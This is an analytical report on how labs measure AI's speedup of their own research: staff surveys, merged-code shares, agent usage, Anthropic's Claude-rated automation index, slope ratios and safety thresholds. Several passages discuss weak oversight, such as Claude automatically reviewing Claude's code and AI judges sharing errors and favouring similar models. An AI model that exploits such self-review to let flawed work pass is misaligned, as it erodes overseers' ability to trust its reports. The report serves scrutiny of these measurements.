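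Anthropic is much more cautious, estimating that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the one its staff reported. In Redwood Research's formula, this corresponds to lowering the exponent for labour from 0.55 to about 0.25. The article treats any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as at least somewhat plausible, and over that range a true 4x gain would speed up progress by between 1.3x and 2.1x. So even if staff productivity were known exactly, it would be unclear whether Anthropic was near its own threshold of a doubling.

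Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate productivity without relying on anyone's impressions. He started from Anthropic's statement that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as before AI agents. He assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time on code, that AI had not sped up anything else, and that they divided their time in the way that most helped research.

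In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work. If the amount of code grows eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would move their time away from coding. They could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, and that would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If the elasticity is high, they would spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the same increase. These are the model's results:

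| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The model depends much more on the quality of the code. Kwa notes that developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code uses 1.83 times as many lines per task, near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is about 4.4x and the gain in research output is 2.1x. Much of the code may also be barely useful. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that the real increase might be closer to 2.5x, which would reduce the gain to about 1.6x. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

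The assumption about working time matters just as much. If researchers had spent 30% of their time on code instead of half, the simple model would give 8^0.3, or about 1.9x. Other critics doubt that people divide their time so rationally. Writing code may be more fun with AI than it used to be, and some of the extra code is for commercial products and doesn't help research. But AI probably also helps with some work besides coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa concludes that the gain is probably above 2x and gives 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. By Redwood Research's formula, a 2.5x gain would make overall progress about 1.4x faster, and Rush's 1.6x would make it about 1.2x faster.

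Kwa's estimate and the staff poll overlap as evidence for a large gain. Cadillac tasks increase both the amount of code and how much people feel they have produced. Employees can also see how much code they are merging and may base their poll answers on it.

### Repeating a survey

A biased survey can still measure change if the bias stays constant. Suppose staff always report 1.5 times the true speedup. If the true speedup rises from 1.2x to 1.8x, their answers will rise from 1.8x to 2.7x. Both answers are too high, but they correctly show an increase of 50%. If staff instead always add 0.6 to the true speedup, their answers will rise from 1.8x to 2.4x, which correctly shows an increase but makes it look like about 33% instead of 50%.

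Anthropic's results don't form a consistent series. The reported gains rise from 1.5x in 2025 to 2.5x in February 2026 and 4x in March, but the questions, the respondents and the type of average all changed. Anthropic also ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. METR used consistent wording for 2025, 2026 and 2027, but respondents answered for all three years in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a prediction. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their predictions with their later answers.

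The bias could drift even if the wording and the respondents stayed the same. As people use AI for more of their work, their memories of working without it become older and less reliable. One Anthropic employee had not written any code themselves for about five months. Task substitution will probably also increase as AI gets better, which would widen the gap between speed and value. News could shift everyone's answers at once, up after an impressive benchmark result or down after a study like METR's trial. If the true speedup stayed at 1.5x while the exaggeration grew from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2, the reported speedup would rise from 2.25x to 3x.

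Occasional experiments on some respondents could detect such drift by showing how far their answers were from measured results at different times. METR suggests that a future survey could take away some participants' AI tools for a month to test how much compensation they would accept. A laboratory could use the same month to compare these participants' output with that of colleagues who kept their tools. But the more AI helps, the more work researchers will lose in a month without it, and the fewer will volunteer.

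## Usage figures and automation ratings from inside the laboratories

Usage figures come from records that a laboratory's software already keeps, so they avoid the guesswork of surveys. But someone still has to decide what to count, and laboratories now use their own models for part of the counting.

### How much code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google's figure is 75%.

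These percentages may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a second share for Anthropic that counts scripts and experimental code as well as production code. Counting this additional code raises Anthropic's share by about ten percentage points, twice the apparent gap between Anthropic and Google. The percentages also depend on whether a company counts lines or characters, and whom it credits when a programmer rewrites half of what a model produced.

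Anthropic's other well-known figure, that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as before AI agents, isn't really separate evidence, because both figures describe merged code and one largely determines the other. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as before, an AI share of 80% would mean that total output had grown fivefold, since handwritten code would now be a fifth of the total. A share of 87.5% would mean eightfold growth, and 90% would mean tenfold.

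The two published figures are not fully consistent. If AI wrote exactly 80% of an eightfold total, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times everything they used to write. Engineers who spend much of the day directing agents probably don't write 60% more code by hand than before. The true AI share may be closer to 90%, or Anthropic may be crediting some of Claude's code to people. Also, one figure describes the typical engineer, while the other covers the whole company.

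Merging code used to mean that a person had checked it. Human review has since become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change. The amount of merged code could therefore depend partly on how strictly Claude reviews its own code. If Claude overlooks the same errors when reviewing code as when writing it, some bad code will get past the automated reviewer.

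Data from outside the laboratories suggest that a lot of extra code never becomes finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads. If releases grow as a fixed power of activity, the exponent is about 0.25, and eight times as much code would lead to about 1.7 times as many releases. This is a rough extrapolation from the largest increase in activity, and a software release isn't a research result, but the 1.7x figure is close to the 1.6x gain in research output that follows from Nate Rush's lower estimate of Anthropic's real increase in code.

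### Agents, hours and dollars

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. An agent-workday is eight hours, so the August figure equals about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

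Running time is an awkward measure of automation. It would halve if a new model finished the same tasks twice as fast, and it would rise if an agent spent hours repeating a failed fix.

OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI per day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A price cut would lower both amounts even if nobody changed how they worked. The gap between the two amounts also means that a few heavy users can raise the organisation's average while most researchers use agents much less.

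Anthropic counts agents instead of hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, the agents would do 90,000 agent-workdays of work per day. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, that much agent work would correspond to about 29,000 human researchers, almost certainly more people than Anthropic employs. Anthropic's staff may use far more agents per person, but the companies may also differ in whether they count agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish, or subagents that other agents start to do parts of their jobs.

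Outside organisations sometimes borrow a laboratory's definitions. When METR estimated how much time its own staff saved with Claude Code, it followed Anthropic in dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI. It measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. If someone types a single instruction and an agent then completes a job that would have taken a person two hours, this counts as a twelvefold saving, even if the agent needs all afternoon. The method is reasonable for measuring human attention, but it doesn't show how much sooner the work is finished. Because METR's result shares Anthropic's definition, it can't be an independent check on that definition.

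The main figures come from only a few kinds of record:

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% of code | Claude's share of merged code | Code repository |
| Anthropic, eight times as much code | Merged code per engineer | Code repository |
| Anthropic, 30,000 agents | Agents running at once on one platform | Agent logs |
| OpenAI, 3.1 agent-workdays | Agents' running time per human workday | Agent logs |
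| OpenAI, over $600 per day | Median researcher's AI use at customer prices | Agent logs |
| OpenAI, task success rates | Delegated tasks that an AI classifier judges successful | Agent logs |
| Anthropic, 26% of research work | Work that Claude "leads", as rated by Claude | Work records, Slack and other documents |

A change in how OpenAI logs its agents could alter three of these figures at once.

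### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI said that it had built an automated research intern. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had set this goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate or limit on how much help the system may need. OpenAI also chose the measurements, so it had a lot of freedom to decide whether it had met the deadline.

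OpenAI's main evidence is that agents succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier examined the agents' work sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But agents still needed a lot of guidance, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. These results are compatible with an AI intern that works under direction, but fall far short of a system that can work alone for days.

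OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. The remaining tasks probably include many with an obvious result, such as a repaired program that now runs, and agents may do better on those than on open-ended analysis. Success rates can also rise because researchers learn what to delegate. If agents succeed at 80% of clearly specified tasks and 40% of vague ones, an even mix gives an overall success rate of 60%. Delegating four clear tasks for every vague one raises it to 72% without any improvement in the agents.

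OpenAI also classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they did more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

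This comparison counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Planning would look small in such a count even if agents did a lot of it, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Even so, OpenAI's conclusion that people still set the priorities is plausible. Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

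Another of OpenAI's figures requires less interpretation. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its advice sessions. Nobody wrote the earlier requests to measure AI, and no model rated them. Better documentation could also have reduced the requests, but OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. The decline is good evidence that agents help with troubleshooting, which is only a small part of research.

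Experiment counts are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity has grown considerably since 2025, and researchers with more computing capacity would run more experiments even without agents.

Usage can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total fell by about 2%. A dashboard that tracked only the newest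 models would have shown a sharp fall in activity, even though researchers had mostly switched to other models.

### How Anthropic's automation index works

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published an index intended to cover all of its AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific categories and 164 are broader headings. If every task belongs to one of the most specific categories, each contains about 40 tasks on average. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level of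 automation.

The levels come from the scale that Epoch AI published in June:

| Level | Name | What it means in Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but the work doesn't change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
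| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so between 64% and 74% was at AL3 itself. None was at AL5. Mint describes AL5 at Anthropic as having no human in the loop, which is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's "little or no" involvement. A task that needs only occasional human approval could therefore be at AL5 on Epoch AI's scale and AL4 on Anthropic's.

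Many news organisations reported the 26%, but their reports add little independent evidence because they all repeat one company's announcement. Some details also changed in the retelling. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. The larger share already includes the smaller one, but "also" suggests that they are separate, in which case they would add up to more than 100%.

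OpenAI used the task categories and Anthropic the scale from the same Epoch AI document, so a flaw in it could affect both laboratories' measurements. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave them out. An AI system might also not need to do some tasks on the list, such as writing a memo for colleagues. The tasks that matter most for a rapid acceleration could therefore be a small part of an index based on the list, or absent from it.

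### How much weight the 26% can bear

The share depends on how much each category counts. If all 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. But a company could instead weight them by working hours, number of tasks or importance to the next model. If Claude leads mostly small, routine jobs, weighting by hours would give a lower share than counting categories equally. An index of this kind could also rise if Anthropic divided its routine work into more categories.

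The headline figure is also sensitive to where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose the categories' true degrees of automation follow a bell curve whose spread didn't change between February and August. With 90% of categories above the AL3 line and 26% above the AL4 line, the lines are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. A rater who is a quarter of a level too generous would then report a true share of 26% as 44%, and a rater who is a quarter of a level too strict would report it as 13%.

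Rating 378 categories instead of a few wouldn't reduce this error, because a generous rater moves every borderline category in the same direction.

The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level. Under the same assumptions, going from 1% to 26% requires the average category to rise by about 0.9 of a level. That is a smaller change than a 26-fold increase suggests, but it is too large to be explained by a small drift in how the rater applies the scale. A constant bias would not explain it either, because with a rater a quarter of a level stricter in both months, the share would still have risen from about 0.2% to 13%.

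The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for the comparison. Anthropic took them from records for July, when agents had already changed what its staff worked on. If it applied the same list to February, the list would include some jobs that people took on only because Claude had reduced the effort involved, and omit others that they had since dropped. Older records may also contain less detail about how people used AI, which could make February look less automated than it was.

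Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't give the speedup, because it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes the work at AL3. Suppose its shares measured how long the work would take without AI, and that the 26% at AL4 now goes ten times faster while the least automated 10% goes no faster. If the remaining 64%, at AL3, goes twice as fast, the whole takes 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 of its former time, a speedup of about 2.2x. If AL3 work goes only 1.2 times as fast, the speedup is about 1.5x. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

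### When Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic used separate Claude models to investigate the work and to rate it. The separation is useful because a model that has just written a long account of how Claude did a task might rate the work too high. But the rater can't easily correct for something the investigator missed. Both models also come from the same company and were probably trained on much of the same data, so they may misread a Slack conversation in the same way.

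Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would produce 33% agreement. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed.

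This makes agreement between AI raters weaker evidence that a rating is correct. Suppose two raters each choose among four possible ratings and are right 80% of the time. If they err independently and pick wrong ratings at random, they will both be wrong 4% of the time, and a rating they agree on will be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but they tend to err on the same cases, so both are wrong 12% of the time. If they choose the same wrong rating in 60% of those cases, a rating they agree on will be wrong about 9% of the time.

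AI judges can also be biased. They tend to give higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after researchers control for differences in ability. A judge that would have made the same mistake is less likely to detect it. This bias would most directly affect OpenAI's success rates if its classifier is similar to the agents it assesses, because the classifier could count a plausible but wrong result as a success. The effect on Anthropic's index is less direct, because the index concerns who did the work more than how well they did it. But the two questions overlap, since a task is at AL4 only if AI really completed most of it.

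The bias could make automation look lower or higher than it is. If a researcher posts an agent's results on Slack under their own name, Claude may attribute the analysis to the researcher and underestimate automation. Claude may also miss human work that leaves few records, such as a corridor conversation that settled which experiment to run, and so overestimate its own role. Reasoning from first principles can't establish which error is larger.

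A second AI rater would help most if it came from another company. In its tests of models as monitors, Apollo Research (2026) found that Anthropic's models make very similar judgements, so a second Anthropic model may add little. But capable models from different companies also share errors, so some checks should not depend on a language model.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, then compared its labels with data that the software had recorded automatically. For example, if the model labels a session as successful coding, the records should usually show that some code changed. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division sounds closer to "leads" if people give only broad instructions, and closer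 to "collaborates" if they decide every step. Automatic records can show how often someone stepped in, but not whether they made the decision that mattered.

That judgement needs people, but not many. If human raters assessed a random 100 of the 378 categories without seeing Claude's ratings, and the differences between their ratings and Claude's had a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.14 levels. That is small enough to detect a bias of a quarter of a level. Raters from Anthropic's research teams might share the enthusiasm that probably affects its staff polls, so some raters should come from outside.

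Anthropic presents the index as a prototype and acknowledges several of these problems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of standard methods across laboratories and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that other laboratories could produce the same measurement and have third parties validate it. If they all used Claude as the rater, though, its leniency would affect every company's figure. If each used its own model, a difference between two companies could come from their raters as easily as from their research. Having every rater assess the same sample of tasks from each company would help separate these effects, but the companies would have to show some of their most confidential work to one another's models or to a trusted outsider.

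## Estimates of the rate of progress

Analysts estimate a laboratory's rate of progress indirectly, by plotting existing test scores against dates and measuring how steeply the scores rise. A dashboard that shows both the scores and the rate therefore shows much of the same data twice.

### A worked slope ratio

A slope ratio is the recent growth rate of a capability measure divided by its earlier growth rate. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic estimates the two rates by splitting its models' scores at a particular model and fitting a straight line to each part.

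In an invented example, a laboratory finishes a model every four months and has not yet released the last two:

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 (unreleased) | 32 (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 120 | 124 | 128 | 132 | 136 | 143 | 147 | 155 | 162 |

Suppose an analyst uses only the released models, splits them at month 16 and counts that month's model in both parts. The first five scores rise by 12 points a year. A line fitted to the scores from month 16 onwards rises by 16.5 points a year, so the slope ratio is 16.5/12, or about 1.4. Other reasonable choices, or small changes in one score, give quite different ratios:

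| Calculation | Early slope (points a year) | Late slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at month 16, released models | 12.0 | 16.5 | 1.38 |
| Break at month 20, released models | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.90 |
| Break at month 16, month-24 model scores 3 points more | 12.0 | 21.0 | 1.75 |
| Break at month 16, month-24 model scores 3 points less | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.00 |
| Break at month 16, all models | 12.0 | 19.2 | 1.60 |
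| Break at month 20, all models | 13.3 | 19.5 | 1.47 |

Moving the break one model later turns an acceleration into a slight slowdown, because the seven-point jump at month 20 then falls in the early period. The released models then appear to have made one leap and returned to their old pace. An error of three points in the latest model's score can also erase the acceleration or double it. That error is small for a real index, since Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3.

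Including the two scores from unreleased models makes the result much steadier. The ratio is then about 1.5 or 1.6 wherever the break falls, which suggests a lasting change rather than a single leap. But outsiders don't have those scores.

If an index is too high by a constant amount, neither slope changes. If it stretches every difference by 10%, both slopes rise by 10%, so their ratio stays the same. Todd reports a claim that Anthropic's scores were too high because it had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. That would distort a comparison with other companies' models, but probably not Anthropic's slope ratio.

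### Anthropic's published ratios

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a growth rate of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. At that stage Anthropic had one outlier, like the jump at month 20 in the example.

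The ratio depends on which models are included, as the July card for Opus 5 shows. Anthropic calculates the ratio from frontier models only, and it classed Opus 5 as a non-frontier model even though its score of 162.1 was nominally the company's highest. The decision is defensible because the difference from Mythos 5, at 161.3, was well within the margin of error. Including Opus 5, a later model with almost the same score, would probably have lowered the ratio slightly.

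The scores also differ in quality. Anthropic used 67 benchmarks to rate Mythos 5 and 40 to rate Opus 5, but only 11 for Opus 4.8, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. Anthropic recalculates every model's score when it adds new results, so the old points on the chart move slightly between cards.

In July, Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration beyond the change at Mythos Preview. Its estimates then rose through the autumn. The Opus 5.5 card in September put the speedup in progress at 1.5x or more, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7x. The Mythos 5.2 card in November put it at 1.88x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62x to 2.28x. Each calculation reuses most of the scores from the one before, so these estimates support one another less than separate measurements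 would.

Anthropic also revised its interpretation in the November card, writing that a change of slope now fits the scores better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, but the unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. METR's 1.9x estimate, published a few days before the card, also used unreleased models.

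Anthropic recalculated the ratio 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2x or more. thezvi fairly objects that Anthropic therefore couldn't confidently say the ratio was below 2x. However, 32 results out of 100 don't imply a 32% probability that progress had doubled. If Anthropic used the same method as for AECI's error bars, it varied only the benchmarks and kept the same models and dates, so the true uncertainty is probably wider in both directions.

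### The test for a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy doesn't rely on the slope ratio alone. One of its two thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such a contribution. The second comparison is a useful safeguard because an unusually slow early period can make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. Infobae reports that METR has warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

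Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A slope ratio of 2 that came entirely from hiring or larger training runs would not meet the threshold.

When Anthropic applied the test to Opus 5, it used the AECI trend and a set of internal measures that combine staff estimates of productivity with usage and output figures. It publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. It concluded that AI was speeding up its work, mainly engineering and much less research judgement, but that the speedup fell short of a sustained doubling of overall progress. Because the test for a doubling draws on benchmark scores, surveys and usage figures, it can't serve as a further check on any of them.

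An estimate reported as "below 2x" can also be very close to 2x. Anthropic's August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2x. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

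The Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus said that the company had met it, because the policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects. Anthropic based this determination on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where research is heading.

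Expectations have an advantage over measurements because a benchmark trend reflects research finished months earlier, so a company that waits for the trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, which is close to a real case of false reassurance. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

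On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would release its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stood relative to its safety policy. ETV Bharat published his statement. Anthropic had apparently not released the analysis by early December.

### Rates from other organisations

Epoch AI measures progress across all laboratories. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best ECI score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gave 14 points a year since September 2024.

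Epoch AI's slope ratio for a break in April 2024 is therefore about 1.9, nearly the same as Anthropic's ratio for a break about eighteen months later. A rate of 14 points a year is about 1.8 times the rate before April 2024 but no faster than the rate since, so it is an acceleration only when compared with the earlier period.

To reduce the influence of such choices, Epoch AI has compared seven possible shapes for a trend. They include one straight line, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models, and several curves that steepen continuously. Another is a line with at most one break, which the software adds only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This is a better safeguard than letting the analyst choose the break after seeing the data, but it can't correct inflated scores.

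METR measures the rate of progress by how long its time horizon takes to double. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 makes progress look almost 50% faster, although the two periods share all the data from 2024 onwards. Newer estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic gave roughly four months in its June article, where it presented the trend as evidence from outside the company. METR ran the tests, but several of the models at the top of its chart are Anthropic's.

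The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses such rates to predict when AI will automate research. Its inputs include time horizons, estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. The group told Todd that its estimate of the gain in researchers' productivity was similar to Redwood Research's estimate of about 1.6x. Under one author's median assumptions, the group's model then put a takeoff about two years away.

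A forecast that extends METR's trend can't confirm that trend. If METR's tasks make models look more capable than they are, both the doubling time and the forecast will be less accurate.

### Where the same data enter twice

The chain starts with models attempting tests. Epoch AI and Anthropic turn the scores into capability indices, and METR turns its own results into time horizons. Analysts then fit lines to the indices and horizons to get rates. Anthropic combines its rate with surveys and usage figures to decide whether it has met its threshold, while forecasters combine METR's rate with productivity estimates and revenue to predict what will happen next. Several datasets enter this chain at more than one point:

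| Data | One point of entry | Another point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test results | The doubling time of the time horizon | ECI, which has the time horizon among its inputs |
| Epoch AI's public scores | The growth rate of ECI | AECI, which takes most of its models from this dataset |
| AECI scores | Anthropic's slope ratio | Naam's comparison with other laboratories and the time horizon that Todd predicted for Mythos Preview |
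| Anthropic's staff polls | The internal measures in Anthropic's test for a doubling | Outsiders' productivity estimates, which often discount the polls |
| Anthropic's merged code | The output figures Anthropic published | Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output |

The last row has another overlap. Kwa (2026) estimates the usefulness of Claude, and he discloses that Claude checked the mathematics behind the estimate and that no second person did. The calculation is simple enough for readers to verify.

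According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figure could help people follow progress. A base model has been trained to predict text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text, so lower values are better. Because perplexity doesn't depend on benchmark graders or staff opinions, it could avoid many of the overlaps among the other indicators. However, OpenAI would still supply the number, and better text prediction doesn't necessarily mean equally better research.

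### Has progress sped up?

Ramez Naam doubts that Mythos Preview showed an acceleration in the field as a whole. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Claude with other companies' models. Mythos Preview was above the trend for Claude but not the trend for all laboratories. Claude models had usually been well behind OpenAI's on this scale, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead.

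Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questions whether the comparison is meaningful. thezvi accepts it but thinks Claude should be measured against earlier Claude models, because they have similar strengths and weaknesses. If the new model no longer lags, something has changed. Comparing Claude with its predecessors is better for judging whether research at Anthropic has sped up, while Naam's comparison is better for judging whether the best available AI is improving faster. However, a company can catch up without a lasting increase in its pace.

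Later public scores are closer to Naam's view. Epoch AI rated GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the existing trend, and noise in the two scores could easily account for the difference.

Soon after Mythos Preview came out, Todd wrote that an acceleration might have started but that it was too early to tell. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. He considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, a new general skill at long tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was much larger.

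Todd expected an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours if the jump was real, and METR's chart later showed about 4. But he also asked whether the next big models would be above trend, and Opus 5 became the first Opus model above Anthropic's trend. The unreleased models then strengthened the case for a lasting change. The Indian Express reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which counts against Todd's second explanation.

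Todd also looked for signs outside the benchmarks. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But the growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's growth rate does. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10x a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd thinks something similar may have happened as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

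The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% in four months, after years of falling by around 30% annually. Better algorithms could raise the price by making each chip more valuable, but so could the popularity of coding agents. Revenue and chip prices are useful on a dashboard because they come from customers and markets, but they measure the pace of research rather indirectly.

The evidence for an acceleration is considerably stronger at Anthropic than across the field, but much of the Anthropic evidence comes from internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Public data can't yet confirm or rule out an acceleration there.

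### Did AI cause it?

A slope ratio measures how fast scores rose but not why, and the scores would be the same if people had made every discovery themselves. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 is a reason for caution, since it was about as large as Anthropic's later one and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its own speedup in 2025, although it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

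Estimates of the rate of progress don't show what caused it. To find the cause, investigators can trace individual advances and ask who made them. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview by interviewing the people involved, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. According to thezvi, Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the part it was least able to substantiate publicly. The interviews concerned work done with earlier models, so they can't show how much Mythos Preview itself sped up the next round of research.

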